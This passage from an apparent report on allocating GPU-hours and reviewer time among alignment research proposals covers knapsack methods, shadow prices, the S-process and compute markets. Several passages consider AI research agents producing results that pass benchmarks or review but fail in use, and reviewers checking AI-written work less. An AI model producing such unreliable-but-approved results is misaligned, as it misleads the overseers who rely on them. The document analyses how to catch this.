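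The same pattern would be more worrying in alignment research, because a false claim that a safety method works may have no visible effect until someone relies on it, while bad code often fails when people use it. An organization that sees its reviewers approving more results with fewer comments should suspect that checks planned to take 6 hours are taking 2.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that people reviewed AI-written changes to public AI research code less often than other changes, typically by 8 percentage points. Weighting the data by contributor eliminated the gap, so it may reflect who submits AI-written code more than how reviewers treat it.

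### Does the ratio favor whatever is easy to score?

In the invented list, ranking by reviewer hour seems to favor work that a benchmark can score. Proposal E, which a benchmark scores, comes first, and D, the threat-model paper, comes last. An organization short of reviewers could fund projects like E every quarter and never fund D. New or rare failures may be among the most dangerous, but Chen and colleagues point out that these failures have no benchmarks, so agents like theirs would have nothing to optimize.

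Ranking proposals by value per reviewer hour favors work that is easy to score. This is partly correct, because such work uses fewer reviewer hours, though a benchmark improvement that nobody needs should still rank low. The ranking becomes biased when the organization underestimates the value of work that is hard to score, or doesn't count the hours needed to check that a benchmark measures the right thing.

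A proposer can also make a project easier to check. D's proposer could separate the argument into explicit claims, attach the evidence for each, and state which experimental results would prove it wrong. If that reduced the reviewing from 40 hours to 15, D would rise from 0.6 points per reviewer hour to 1.6, just above C. Chen and colleagues' frozen write-ups and hidden tests also make checking easier. Repeat experiments can replace some reviewing too, but they use GPU-hours. D's proposer might drop the important claims because they are the hardest to test, in which case D's value should fall as well.

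For results that remain hard to check, the organization can put a price on being wrong. Kuhle's model gives a reader three choices: ignore a result, trust it, or check it first. Suppose a result is worth 45 points if it's true and does 100 points of damage if the organization relies on it and it's false. Checking takes 10 reviewer hours, and one more reviewer hour would let the organization gain 1.5 points elsewhere (the shadow price of an hour), so the check costs 15 points. If *p* is the chance that the result is true, the choices are worth:

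Ignore: 0

Trust: 45*p* − 100(1 − *p*)

Check: 45*p* − 15

Checking is best when *p* is between 33% and 85%. Below that range, the result isn't worth the time it takes to check, and above it, the organization does better to trust the result without checking. If the shadow price doubles to 3 points an hour, the range shrinks to between 67% and 70%, so the organization would check almost nothing. Kuhle predicts a similar decline in checking across research in general as writing gets easier, with readers ignoring unknown authors and trusting famous ones without checking their work. The prediction comes from a theoretical model, without data.

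This calculation assumes that checking catches every error. At *p* = 70%, a perfect check is worth 16.5 points and trusting the result is worth 1.5. If the check catches only half of the false results, it is also worth 1.5 points, so the 10 hours add nothing. For the kind of work that concerns Bowkis and colleagues, adding reviewer hours may therefore be less useful than finding a better test or relying less on the result.

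The ranking can also account for the expected damage from a proposal. Suppose there is a 15% chance that E's fix looks good on the benchmark but fails in use, and that relying on it would then do 60 points of damage. The expected damage is 9 points, which reduces E's value from 30 to 21 and its ratio from 5 to 3.5, below F's 4. F and the other proposals need deductions for their own risks too, so E might still come first.

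The organization can estimate these risks by picking a few accepted results at random each year and checking them far more thoroughly than usual. If two out of ten fail, a 15% risk is plausible, though ten results are too few to distinguish it from 5% or 40%. The audits will also miss errors that even a thorough reviewer can't see, so the estimate will probably be too low for the fuzziest work.

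## Choosing a set of projects under one budget

Once every proposal has an expected value and a resource estimate, the organization has to choose which set of proposals to fund. Suppose it has 10,000 GPU-hours for the quarter and plenty of reviewer time, so GPU-hours are the only limit. It wants the set with the greatest total value that needs at most 10,000 GPU-hours.

This is the knapsack problem, named after a traveler who wants to pack the most valuable load that fits in one bag. In symbols, project *i* has value *v*ᵢ and uses *r*ᵢ units of the resource, and the budget is *R*. Let *x*ᵢ be 1 if the organization funds the project and 0 if it doesn't. The task is to choose the *x*'s to

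maximize *v*₁*x*₁ + *v*₂*x*₂ + … + *v*ₙ*x*ₙ

while keeping *r*₁*x*₁ + *r*₂*x*₂ + … + *r*ₙ*x*ₙ ≤ *R*

A company with more worthwhile investments than capital has the same problem, known in finance as capital rationing. Lorie and Savage wrote about it in *Three Problems in Rationing Capital* (1955), and the mathematician George Dantzig wrote about the knapsack version in *Discrete-Variable Extremum Problems* (1957).

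### Why the ratio order works

The problem is easy if the organization can fund a fraction of a project and get the same fraction of its value. It can then maximize total value by ranking the projects by value per unit of budget and funding them from the top until the budget runs out. Martello and Toth (1990), in *0-1 Knapsack problem*, credit this result to Dantzig and prove it by showing that moving budget from a higher-ranked project to a lower-ranked one cannot raise the total value.

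Take any plan that spends hours on one project while another project with a higher ratio could still use more. Move one hour from the lower ratio to the higher. The plan uses the same number of hours as before, and its value rises by the difference between the two ratios. For example, a plan that funds part of E while A still needs hours gains 2.5 points for every 1,000 hours it moves from E to A. The only plans that no swap can improve are those that follow the ratio order, and the best of these uses the whole budget. (Projects with equal ratios can go in either order.)

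With 10,000 GPU-hours, the ratio order gives:

| Project | Value per 1,000 GPU-hours | GPU-hours | Total hours so far | Total value so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D. Threat-model paper | 240 | 100 | 100 | 24 |
| B. Replication of safety results | 40 | 500 | 600 | 44 |
| C. Oversight with a weaker judge | 15 | 3,000 | 3,600 | 89 |
| A. Interpretability of a large model | 10 | 6,000 | 9,600 | 149 |
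| E. Agents searching for scored fixes (a tenth of it) | 7.5 | 400 | 10,000 | 152 |

If the organization funds only whole projects, it chooses D, B, C and A, which use 9,600 hours and are worth 149 points. No set of whole projects can be worth more than the 152 points in the last row, because allowing partial projects can't lower the best possible total. The organization therefore knows, without checking any other set, that its choice is at most 3 points below the best, though in this case no other set is worth more.

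### Indivisible projects

The ratio order can fail badly when projects are all or nothing. Suppose the budget is 100 hours. One project needs 1 hour and is worth 2 points, and another needs 100 hours and is worth 100. The small project has twice the ratio, so it goes first, and the large one no longer fits. The organization gets 2 points instead of 100 and leaves 99 hours unused.

A simple fix is to compare the ratio-ordered set with the most valuable single project and take whichever is worth more. This guarantees at least half of the best possible value, as long as every project would fit in the budget by itself. Adding the first project that doesn't fit to the projects ahead of it in the ratio order gives a total value at least as high as the upper bound, which counts only part of that project. So either the projects ahead or the one that didn't fit must be worth at least half of the best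 possible value.

This repair also can't guarantee more than half of the best possible total. Suppose the budget is again 100 hours, and the options are the 1-hour project worth 2 points and two 50-hour projects worth 50 points each. Choosing by ratio funds the small project and one large one, for 52 points. The repair doesn't help, because the best single project is worth only 50. Funding both large projects would have given 100.

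Such losses need projects that are large compared with the budget. If no project uses more than a tenth of the budget, the ratio order fills at least nine-tenths of it with the best ratios available, so it gets at least 90% of the best value. Projects A, E and F are much larger than that, and the ratio order can go wrong with them. Here are three budgets for the six proposals:

| | 6,000 GPU-hours | 9,500 GPU-hours | 10,000 GPU-hours |
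|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio order, stopping at the first project that doesn't fit | 89 | 89 | 149 |
| Ratio order, skipping projects that don't fit | 89 | 119 | 149 |
| Best set of whole projects | 89 | 129 | 149 |
| Upper bound | 113 | 148 | 152 |

With a budget of 9,500 hours, funding D, B and C leaves 100 hours too few for A. If the organization skips A and continues down the list, it adds E and gets 119 points. The best set is A, C and D, worth 129 points, which requires giving up B, the project with the second-highest ratio.

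With six proposals there are just 64 possible sets, so a spreadsheet can check them all. Thirty proposals have more than a billion, and for a list of that length the usual exact method is dynamic programming. Bellman (1957), in *Comment on Dantzig's Paper on Discrete Variable Extremum Problems*, notes that Dantzig's paper already used it for an exact solution. The method goes through the projects one at a time and records the greatest value possible for every number of hours up to the budget. For each new project there are two options:

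Best value with *h* hours = the larger of (best value without the project) and (the project's value + best value of the earlier projects with *h* − *r* hours)

Here *r* is the number of hours the new project needs. With 30 proposals, a budget of 9,500 hours and steps of 100 hours, the table has fewer than 3,000 entries.

Martello and Toth describe a shortcut that discards any set if another set is worth at least as much and uses no more hours. B alone gives 20 points for 500 hours, but D alone gives 24 for 100, so the program can discard B alone and keep B only in combination with D. Taking the six proposals in ratio order with a budget of 9,500 hours, the program never has to store more than nine sets at once.

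The set with the highest estimated total may not be the best one if the estimates are wrong. At 9,500 hours, that set includes A (60 points), while the ratio order includes B and E instead (50 points together). Correcting for the optimizer's curse lowers A to 36 points and raises B and E to 58 together. B and E stay ahead even with the higher average for large projects, which puts A at 52. The organization would do better to ask whether A needs its full 6,000 hours, because cutting 100 of them would make room for B and raise the total from 129 to 149. A cut of less than 2% is well within the error of most GPU estimates.

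Dividing value by the square root of GPU-hours, rather than by GPU-hours, favors large projects more, but it removes every guarantee, even with the single-project check. Baliga, Xie and Byju (2026) prove this in *Greedy+Singleton for knapsack-constrained monotone submodular maximization has approximation ratio exactly β\*≈0.42944*. Suppose the budget is 100 GPU-hours, and the proposals are a hundred 1-hour projects worth 1 point each and one 100-hour project worth 11 points. The large project scores 1.1 (11 divided by the square root of 100) and each small one scores 1, so the large one goes first and uses the whole budget. The organization gets 11 points instead of the 100 it would get from the small projects.

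### Overlapping projects

So far, each project's value has been the same whatever else the organization funds. But suppose one project is worth 40 points alone and another 30, and 20 points of each could come from informing the same decision. Together they are worth 50 points instead of 70. If the organization has already funded the first, the second adds only 10.

The remedy is to re-rank the remaining projects after each choice, using the value each would add to the projects already chosen. Suppose these two projects need 1,000 GPU-hours each, and so does a third, unrelated project worth 25 points. With 2,000 hours and a fixed ranking, the organization picks the projects worth 40 and 30 and gets 50 points. If it re-ranks after picking the first, the second would add 10 points and the third would add 25, so it picks the third and gets 65.

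Overlap weakens the guarantees. Baliga and colleagues prove that re-ranking, combined with the single-project check, always gets at least 42.9% of the best possible value, compared with 50% when values add up. The 42.9% guarantee applies if the organization skips projects that don't fit. If it stops at the first project that doesn't fit, the guarantee falls to 35.8%.

In the worst case, the best set includes two large projects that each need about 46% of the budget. Many small projects each duplicate a little of the large projects' value and offer slightly more value per unit of budget. Choosing the small projects first gradually reduces what the large ones would add and uses up the budget until neither fits. An organization whose agents propose dozens of small follow-ups to the same few questions could drift toward this situation. If no project needs more than a tenth of the budget, the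 guarantee for re-ranking alone improves to at least 59% of the best set's value.

*A note on maximizing a submodular set function subject to a knapsack constraint* (Sviridenko, 2004) gives a method that guarantees at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, of the best value. As *Submodular Optimization with Applications to Decision and Control* (2026) describes it, the organization runs the re-ranking procedure from every starting set of up to three projects that fits the budget, and keeps the best result. *A Refined Analysis of Submodular Greedy* (Kulik, Schwartz and Shachnai, 2021) shows that starting sets of up to two projects are enough for the same guarantee. With the six proposals and 9,500 hours, the procedure starts from A and C, adds D, and finds the best set, which the plain ratio order missed.

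All of these guarantees require the value function to be monotone and submodular. Monotone means that adding a project never lowers the total value. Submodular means that a project never adds more to a larger set than to a smaller set within it. A project that lends support to a false safety claim could violate the first condition, and projects that need each other violate the second.

The number of sets that Sviridenko's method evaluates grows with the fifth power of the number of projects. A computer can evaluate them quickly if it has a formula for the value of any set, but no reviewer can judge thousands of combinations. One way to get a formula is to list the decisions that each project could inform, assign points to the decisions instead of the projects, and count each decision once. In the example, the first project has 20 points of its own, the second has 10, and they share a decision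 worth 20, so the pair is worth 50. Reviewers then judge only the decisions, and the formula satisfies both conditions.

### Prerequisites

Some projects are useful only because they make others possible. Suppose a set of test cases takes 1,500 GPU-hours to build and is worth nothing by itself. Two experiments need it, one worth 50 points and the other 35, and each takes another 1,000 hours. If each project is scored separately, the test cases come last and never get funding, while the experiments score 50 and 35 points per thousand hours even though neither can run without them.

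The organization should score them as bundles:

| Bundle | Value | GPU-hours | Value per 1,000 GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test cases and first experiment | 50 | 2,500 | 20 |
| Test cases and second experiment | 35 | 2,500 | 14 |
| Test cases and both experiments | 85 | 3,500 | 24.3 |

The bundle with both experiments has the highest ratio and would rank ahead of C. If the organization has already spent the hours on the test cases, the experiments' ratios go back to 50 and 35 points per thousand hours, because only the experiments' own hours remain to be spent.

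The prerequisite may also fail. If the test cases have an 80% chance of working, the full bundle's expected value is 68 points. Its expected use is 3,100 hours, since the experiments use their 2,000 hours only if the test cases work. The ratio falls to 21.9.

Bundles make it easy to count value twice. If the proposer of the test cases claims the 85 points and the proposer of each experiment also claims a share, the list shows 170 points for a bundle worth only 85. A tool that could support ten experiments should get credit only for those that the organization or someone else will run.

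### Shared assumptions

Projects can share an assumption, as the ten safety papers in the earlier example did. Two interpretability projects might both assume that a model's important computations take a form people can recognize.

Suppose each of two projects has a 30% chance of success. If their outcomes are independent, both fail with probability 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%, so the chance of at least one success is 51%. If their outcomes are perfectly correlated, they succeed or fail together, so the chance of at least one success is 30%.

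The value of a second success determines whether the difference affects expected value. The table shows the expected value of funding both projects under three assumptions about the benefits.

| Benefit | Independent projects | Perfectly correlated projects |
|---|---|---|
| 100 points for each success | 60 | 60 |
| 100 points for one success, nothing more for a second | 51 | 30 |
| 100 points only if both succeed | 9 | 30 |

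In the first row, spreading the budget over more projects changes only the variance. The average stays at 60 points because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, however closely the projects are related. If the projects are independent, the standard deviation falls from about 92 points to about 65. An organization that wants the highest expected value should not give up any of it to reduce the variance.

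Spreading raises expected value in the second row, where two projects are alternative ways to solve the same problem and one solution is enough. Once the organization has funded the first project, a second that depends entirely on the same assumption adds nothing. An independent project with only a 10% chance of success would add 7 points, because it has a 10% chance of earning the 100 points in the 70% of cases where the first project fails.

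Most real cases are in between. Suppose the shared assumption has a 50% chance of being true, and if it is true, each project succeeds with probability 60%, independently of the other. Each still has a 30% chance overall. The chance of at least one success is 0.5 × (1 − 0.4 × 0.4), or 42%, so the second project adds 12 percentage points. An independent project with a 20% chance would add 14, so it would be the better choice if it needed the same number of hours.

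Concern about bad quarters often belongs in the second row too. If the organization would lose its funding after a quarter without any success, the first success is worth more than the second, and independent projects have a higher expected value once the estimate includes that loss. But if nothing depends on having at least one success, the organization has no reason to fund a weaker project for the sake of variety.

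The third row is less familiar. When two parts of a safety case are each useless without the other, the pair is worth more if both tend to succeed or fail together. An organization that deliberately bases them on different assumptions lowers its chance of completing the case.

For safety techniques already in use, redundancy works like the second row, since one working safeguard may be enough to prevent a failure. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) compares seven alignment techniques with seven ways they could fail, because extra layers of protection help only if they don't all fail under the same conditions. An organization could make a similar table for its proposals, with a row for each project and a column for each assumption. The table would show which projects share an assumption, but reviewers would still have to guess how likely each assumption is to be true.

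### Marginal value curves and the S-process

Many projects can run at more than one size. Proposal E, for example, is a search that could run for 1,000 hours or for 4,000. The early hours probably find the easiest fixes, so E's 30 points might consist of 14 for the first thousand hours, 9 for the second, 5 for the third and 2 for the fourth. These figures form E's marginal value curve. The organization gives each block of hours to the project where it adds the most value, and by the same swap argument as before, it stops when moving a block to another project would not increase the total value.

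With this curve, spending the 400 hours left over from the 10,000-hour budget on E adds 5.6 points, for a total of 154.6. This exceeds the upper bound of 152 because the bound was calculated as if a tenth of E's hours would give only a tenth of its value.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommends grants to the investor Jaan Tallinn, uses such curves to distribute money. According to its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), that year's round had twelve evaluators, called recommenders. For each application, a recommender specified how the value of another dollar changes as the applicant receives more. Tallinn specified similar curves for how much money to entrust to each recommender. The recommenders discussed the applications and adjusted their curves, and software simulated many ways of dividing the money among the applicants. Tallinn could then adjust the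 final amounts. The fund recommended $34.33 million in grants, more than the $10 million to $20 million it had expected.

The method doesn't require recommenders to agree. Suppose one of three recommenders thinks a project is worth 20 points and the other two think it is worth nothing, while all three think a second project is worth 8. If the organization averages their scores, the second project ranks higher, with 8 points to the first's 6.7. If each recommender has a separate share of the budget, the one who favors the first project can fund it.

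The fund combines both approaches. It adds a simulated recommender, the Synthetic Mean Recommender, which averages everyone's curves. In 2025 it directed $3.58 million, about a tenth of the total, and the rest followed the recommenders' individual curves. The recommenders worked in three groups. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organization, received $1.56 million of its $1.61 million from one three-person group. It received nothing from the simulated recommender, perhaps partly because the group's money had already reduced the value of giving more. FAR AI, another safety organization, received $676,000 of its $919,000 from the simulated recommender.

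Giving judges separate budgets protects projects that only one expert understands, but it also funds that expert's mistakes. The optimizer's curse applies to judges as well as projects. With the same 20-point error spread as before, the most enthusiastic of twelve judges will overrate a typical project by about 33 points on average. When judges agree as rarely as the TASTE researchers did, an organization should probably allocate more than a tenth of the budget by the judges' average ratings.

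The curves remain useful after the first allocation. In *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025), the fund reran the simulation with $5 million more and with $15 million more. With the extra $5 million, the charity SecureBio would receive $780,000, the largest amount, and METR would receive $220,000. With the extra $15 million, SecureBio would receive only $950,000, while METR would receive the most, $1.21 million. A single score per organization couldn't have shown this change of order. Part of the change may be due to the different rule the fund used to divide the last $10 million among the recommenders.

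An alignment organization could use the same method for GPU-hours. Each reviewer would draw a curve for every project that can run at several sizes, and the reviewers would use a program to take turns placing blocks of, say, 500 hours. A project that can't run below a minimum size would need a curve that stays at zero until that size. The rule of always taking the best next block fails for such a curve, so the program would have to treat the minimum as one indivisible project.

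Proposers can gain hours just by asking for more if reviewers base the shape of a project's curve on the amount requested. Suppose two projects both start at 10 points per thousand hours, one proposer asks for 2,000 hours and the other for 8,000, and a hurried reviewer draws each curve as a straight line down to zero at the amount requested. If the budget runs out when another thousand hours is worth 5 points, the first project gets 1,000 hours and the second gets 4,000. Proposers should therefore state what each additional block of hours would let them find out, and reviewers could draw the curve from that description before they see the total request.

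## Choosing when several resources are scarce

The best set for 10,000 GPU-hours (D, B, C and A) would also take 115 reviewer hours. If the organization has only 70, both budgets limit what it can fund, and ranking by either ratio selects the wrong set.

| Method | Projects | GPU-hours used | Reviewer hours used | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value per GPU-hour | D, B | 600 | 65 | 44 |
| Value per reviewer hour | E, A | 10,000 | 26 | 90 |
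| Best set | A, C | 9,000 | 50 | 105 |

D and B rank highest by value per GPU-hour and together take 65 reviewer hours. Every other project needs more than the remaining five, so 9,400 GPU-hours go unused. E ranks highest by value per reviewer hour. F doesn't fit beside it, and A then takes the last of the GPU-hours, leaving 44 reviewer hours unused. Neither ratio accounts for the other resource. The best set is A and C, which rank in the middle of both lists.

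### Shadow prices

A better method counts how much of both resources each project uses and weights each resource by its shadow price, the extra total value that one more unit would allow.

Shadow prices are easiest to find if the organization can fund part of a project and get the same share of its value. A spreadsheet's linear programming tool can then find the best plan, which is to fund all of A and C, 76% of B and 15% of E. This plan uses up both budgets and is worth 124.9 points.

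The two part-funded projects determine the prices. If B were worth more than the resources it uses, the organization would gain by funding more of it. If B were worth less, the organization would gain by funding less. B must therefore be worth exactly what its resources cost, and the same goes for E. Let *p* be the price of 1,000 GPU-hours and *q* the price of one reviewer hour:

B: 0.5*p* + 25*q* = 20

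E: 4*p* + 6*q* = 30

The solution is about 6.5 points per 1,000 GPU-hours and 0.67 points per reviewer hour. The 0.67 is the net gain from one more reviewer hour. With that hour, the organization can fund another 4.1% of B, which adds 0.82 points. B then needs a few more GPU-hours, so the organization funds 0.5% less of E and loses 0.15 points.

At these prices, the six projects look like this:

| Project | Value | Cost of its resources | Difference | Share funded |
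|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Interpretability of a large model | 60 | 52.4 | +7.6 | 100% |
| C. Oversight with a weaker judge | 45 | 39.6 | +5.4 | 100% |
| B. Replication of safety results | 20 | 20.0 | 0 | 76% |
| E. Agents searching for scored fixes | 30 | 30.0 | 0 | 15% |
| D. Threat-model paper | 24 | 27.5 | −3.5 | 0% |
| F. Pretraining-data study | 48 | 60.0 | −12.0 | 0% |

Puchinger, Raidl and Pferschy (2007), in *The Multidimensional Knapsack Problem*, prove that this pattern always holds. When partial funding is allowed, the best plan fully funds every project worth more than the resources it uses and gives nothing to projects worth less. Only projects worth exactly as much as the resources they use can be partly funded.

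A resource that the plan doesn't use up has a shadow price of zero. If there were 150 reviewer hours, more than all six projects need, only GPU-hours would have a positive shadow price, and the method would reduce to ranking projects by value per GPU-hour.

### What changes when projects are indivisible

The prices also give an upper bound on the value of any set of whole projects. A set's value equals the value of its resources at these prices plus its projects' differences in the table. The differences add at most 7.6 + 5.4 = 13.0 points. The resources add at most 64.9 points for all the GPU-hours and 46.9 for all the reviewer hours, so no set that fits both budgets can be worth more than about 125 points.

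Selecting only whole projects yields just 105 points because A and C leave 1,000 GPU-hours and 20 reviewer hours that no other project can use. B would need five more reviewer hours, and E would need 3,000 more GPU-hours. At the shadow prices, the unused resources are worth 19.9 points, which accounts for the whole gap.

With 75 reviewer hours instead of 70, B fits and the total rises by 20 points, to 125. The shadow price predicts a gain of only 3.4 points. One to four extra hours would add nothing, and the organization could lose 20 reviewer hours without losing any value. A manager with a few large projects should therefore ask how many more hours would let in another project, rather than rely on the value of a single extra hour.

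Prices can also lead to the wrong set of proposals. If the organization has 10,500 GPU-hours and 70 reviewer hours, the shadow prices stay the same and still favor A and C. But A, B and E now fit within both budgets and are worth 110 points together. No other pair of prices would single out that set, because any prices low enough to make both B and E look worth funding also value C's resources at less than 40 points, and C is worth 45. *Methods for the Solution of the Multidimensional 0/1 Knapsack Problem* (1967) warned that using such prices as multipliers to combine several budgets into one doesn't generally give the exact solution.

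The error is small when the projects are small. With two budgets, there is always a best plan that part-funds at most two projects. If the organization drops those two, the remaining whole projects fit both budgets, and the loss is less than the value of two projects. If the best plan for a list of 200 small projects is worth 500 points and no project is worth more than 5, the loss is under 10 points, or 2%. Errors in the value estimates will usually matter more.

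With a few large projects, the organization should compare whole sets of projects instead, as it would with one budget. A solver can also handle long lists. Cacchiani, Iori and colleagues (2022) report in *Knapsack problems* that commercial software easily solves test problems with 100 items and 30 budgets. Larger problems can be much harder, and of 60 in the same collection, only nine had known best solutions. Few research organizations will have a list that long.

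Prices are still useful after the organization has chosen its set. Suppose a proposal worth 12 points arrives in the middle of the quarter and needs 600 GPU-hours and 8 reviewer hours. Those resources are worth 9.3 points at these prices, so the proposal is worth funding. A and C left enough of both resources for it, so the organization can fund it without reopening its other decisions.

### Combining budgets into one ratio

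Researchers looked for shortcuts because solving these problems exactly was slow. *An Approach to Linear Programming with 0-1 Variables* (Senju and Toyoda, 1968) describes a method for firms that must choose among hundreds of orders with limited machine time, specialists and materials. The method starts by accepting every project. It weights each resource by how far total demand exceeds the amount available, divides each project's value by its weighted resource use, and drops the projects with the lowest ratios until the rest fit. It then puts back any dropped project that still fits.

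The six projects need 216% of the GPU-hours and 190% of the reviewer hours, so the excesses are 116% and 90%. A needs 60% of the GPU-hours and 29% of the reviewer hours, so its ratio is:

60 / (0.60 × 1.16 + 0.29 × 0.90) = 63

The other proposals score 61 (C), 55 (E), 53 (B), 46 (D) and 44 (F). Dropping F, D, B and E in turn leaves A and C, the best set. The method works here because its weights equate one reviewer hour with about 111 GPU-hours, close to the 103 that the shadow prices imply.

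*A Simplified Algorithm for Obtaining Approximate Solutions to Zero-One Programming Problems* (Toyoda, 1975) describes a method that starts with no projects and adds them one at a time. It weights each resource by the share already used, and updates the weights after each choice. On the six projects, it gives both resources equal weight at first and picks A. A uses a much larger share of the GPU-hours than of the reviewer hours, so GPU-hours now have about twice the weight. The method then picks B, which scores slightly higher than C, and no other project fits. The organization gets 80 points instead of 105.

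One small example is weak evidence about which method is better. *Empirical Analysis of Various Multi-Dimensional Knapsack Heuristics* (Cho, 2002) compared three methods on 1,120 problems, each with two budgets and 100 items. The third method came from Loulou and Michaelides, whose *New Greedy-Like Heuristics for the Multidimensional 0-1 Knapsack Problem* (1979) reports average errors below about 1%. The table shows how often each method was the sole winner in Cho's tests, where a tight budget covered 30% of total demand and a loose one covered 70%.

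| Budgets | Senju–Toyoda | Toyoda | Loulou–Michaelides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both tight | 15 | 87 | 123 |
| First tight, second loose | 186 | 22 | 15 |
| First loose, second tight | 184 | 24 | 13 |
| Both loose | 17 | 41 | 147 |

Senju and Toyoda's method does best when one resource is much scarcer than the other, because its weights emphasize the scarcer one from the start. In the sample of results Cho prints, this method and Toyoda's usually come within 3% of the best known value, but on one problem they fall short by 10% and 7% respectively.

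Cho also reviews a 1990 study in which Fox and Nachtsheim tested six rules on 1,440 problems. The simplest rule, which gives every resource equal weight, did best unless some resources were much scarcer than others. On the invented list, that rule puts A first and then ties C with E, so the organization gets either 105 or 90 points, depending on which it takes next.

Ranking projects by value divided by resource use seems to work better when resources are weighted by their shadow prices than by these improvised weights. Puchinger and colleagues measured the share of the ranked list between the first project that the best set left out and the last one that it included. This stretch averaged 18% of the list with shadow prices and 31% with Senju and Toyoda's weights. The best set included every project above the stretch and none below it. An organization could therefore accept the top of the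 list, reject the bottom and compare sets of projects only in the middle.

### The dispute over product mix

Supporters of Goldratt's theory of constraints and users of linear programming have argued over the same problem in factories. Hsu and Chung (1998) summarize the exchange in *The TOC-based algorithm for solving product mix problems*. In 1992, Luebbe and Finch preferred the theory of constraints because it shows managers how much each product earns per minute of bottleneck time. A year later, Plenert gave two examples with several bottlenecks in which the theory did not produce the best plan.

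Hsu and Chung adapt one of those examples. A factory makes four products on seven machines, each with 2,400 minutes available. The usual rule treats the most overloaded machine, which is 1,050 minutes over its limit, as the bottleneck. On that machine, the lowest-ranked product earns $2 per minute and the highest-ranked earns $16. The rule cuts output of the lowest-ranked product from 150 units to 80, and the resulting plan would earn $14,100. But the factory can't carry out this plan because it would overload two other machines by 500 and 550 minutes.

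Linear programming gives a plan that does fit and earns $11,873. It makes more of the lowest-ranked product (101 units) and cuts the highest-ranked from 70 units to about 51. This is because the shadow price, the value of one more minute, is only $0.53 on the machine treated as the bottleneck in the ranking, but $3.87 on one of the machines left out of the ranking. The most overloaded resource isn't necessarily the most valuable one, so a research manager can't set prices from queue length alone.

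Hsu and Chung repair the rule by applying it to each overloaded machine in turn. At each step they recalculate what a product earns and how many minutes it uses, including the changes that cutting it would cause on the machines already dealt with. On their example, the repaired rule takes the same steps as the dual simplex method, a standard linear programming algorithm.

Some defenders say the theory of constraints is meant for uncertain conditions. *When less is better* argues that it looks for good enough solutions and shouldn't be compared with methods that look for the best one. Kee and Schmidt (2000), in *A comparative analysis of utilizing activity-based costing and the theory of constraints*, reply that its procedure for choosing products also ignores randomness. The factory protects against randomness afterwards, by keeping spare stock in front of the bottleneck and spare capacity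 elsewhere.

The reply is convincing, because a plan that overloads a machine by more than a fifth isn't good enough under any conditions. A research organization can still adopt the idea of keeping spare capacity. If reviews often take longer than expected, it could solve the two-budget problem with 60 reviewer hours instead of 70 and hold the other 10 in reserve. This would not change the selection in the invented case, since A and C need only 50 hours.

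### Where an organization can get prices

The easiest way to estimate the value of one more unit of each resource is to enter the proposals and budgets into the model and solve the version with partial funding. For large projects, it is more informative to solve the whole-project version again with a slightly larger budget. In the example, this would show that five more reviewer hours add 20 points.

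But the prices can be no more accurate than the central estimates, and the teams may know things that the center doesn't. An internal market lets teams act on that knowledge. Waldspurger, Hogg and colleagues (1992) built an early one, *Spawn*, for idle time on networked workstations, with currency serving as a form of priority.

Google tried the idea on a much larger scale in the late 2000s. *Using a Market Economy to Provision Compute Resources Across Planet-wide Clusters* (Stokely, Winget and colleagues, 2025) describes six experimental auctions over several months, with around 100 bidders. Google gave engineering teams budget dollars to buy and sell processors, memory and disk space in specific clusters of machines. A team could bid for a whole bundle, since processors are of little use without memory in the same place, and could name several bundles that would suit it equally well.

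A program then ran a clock auction. It set a low starting price for each resource, added up what teams would buy at those prices, and raised the price of any resource that was oversubscribed. It repeated this until demand no longer exceeded supply, and every winner paid the same price per unit of a given resource.

This kind of auction can find the shadow prices for the six proposals if each proposer bids the project's full value and each price rises smoothly in proportion to the percentage by which demand exceeds the budget. F drops out first, followed by D, E and B. A and C win, and the prices stop at about 6.5 points per 1,000 GPU-hours and 0.67 points per reviewer hour. But with a budget of 10,500 GPU-hours, no such auction could find the best set, because no prices exclude C while keeping B and E. Stokely and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure doesn't explicitly optimize anything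 and may stop far from the best allocation.

Google's auctions changed what teams did. Prices rose in crowded clusters, and some large teams sold their space there and moved. Others paid a large premium to stay, presumably because moving would have taken a lot of engineering work. A central planner would have had to guess how much work. But teams also learned to profit from price differences between successive auctions, so Google designed a stricter budgeting process to discourage hoarding and inflated requests. Stokely and colleagues call their results preliminary, and they had no comparison group.

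Researchers may not want to bid for their computing time. *Practical Market-Based Resource Allocation* (2007) reports on working auctions for two shared research systems, where some users wouldn't or couldn't accept the uncertainty. The designers let users buy immediately at a higher price and taxed saved credits. Shneidman, Ng and colleagues observed in *Why Markets Could (But Don't Currently) Solve Resource Allocation Problems in Systems* (2005) that market-based projects recurred every few years but hadn't caught on.

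A market price also depends on how much each team can pay, which may have little to do with the value of its research. Suppose A's team has 40 credits and F's team has 90, and only one of the two projects fits into the 10,000 GPU-hours. F's team can offer 11.3 credits per thousand GPU-hours and A's team only 6.7, so F wins and the organization gets 48 points instead of 60. Whoever hands out the credits therefore largely decides the research priorities. Stokely and colleagues don't say how Google divided its budget dollars among teams. Teams may also bid too little for work that mainly helps other teams, such as a shared set of test cases.

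Reviewer hours would be harder to trade than processors, because reviewers in different specialties can't easily replace each other. A market for each specialty might have only two or three bidders, too few to set a reliable price.

A small organization could instead ask its leaders how many GPU-hours they would give up for one more reviewer hour. If they say 100, A's 20 reviewer hours count as 2,000 GPU-hours. That brings A's total to 8,000 GPU-hours and its score to 7.5 points per thousand. C also scores 7.5 and the other proposals score less, so the organization funds A and C.

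Any answer between about 82 and 143 leads to the same choice. With an answer of 50, B and D rank first and the organization gets 44 points. With an answer of 200, A and E rank first and it gets 90 points. The leaders should therefore check which projects they would fund under their answer before they settle on it. If two leaders give answers as far apart as 50 and 200, the organization should compare the sets of projects directly.

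## Ordering the queue and stopping projects early

Once an organization has chosen its projects, it still has to decide which to do first. The order matters when delay makes a result less valuable, or when one project's result could lead the organization to change or cancel another.

### The cost of delay

Wayne Smith solved the basic ordering problem in 1956 for a factory with one machine. His rule is to divide each job's cost of delay by the machine time it needs, then run the jobs from the highest quotient to the lowest.

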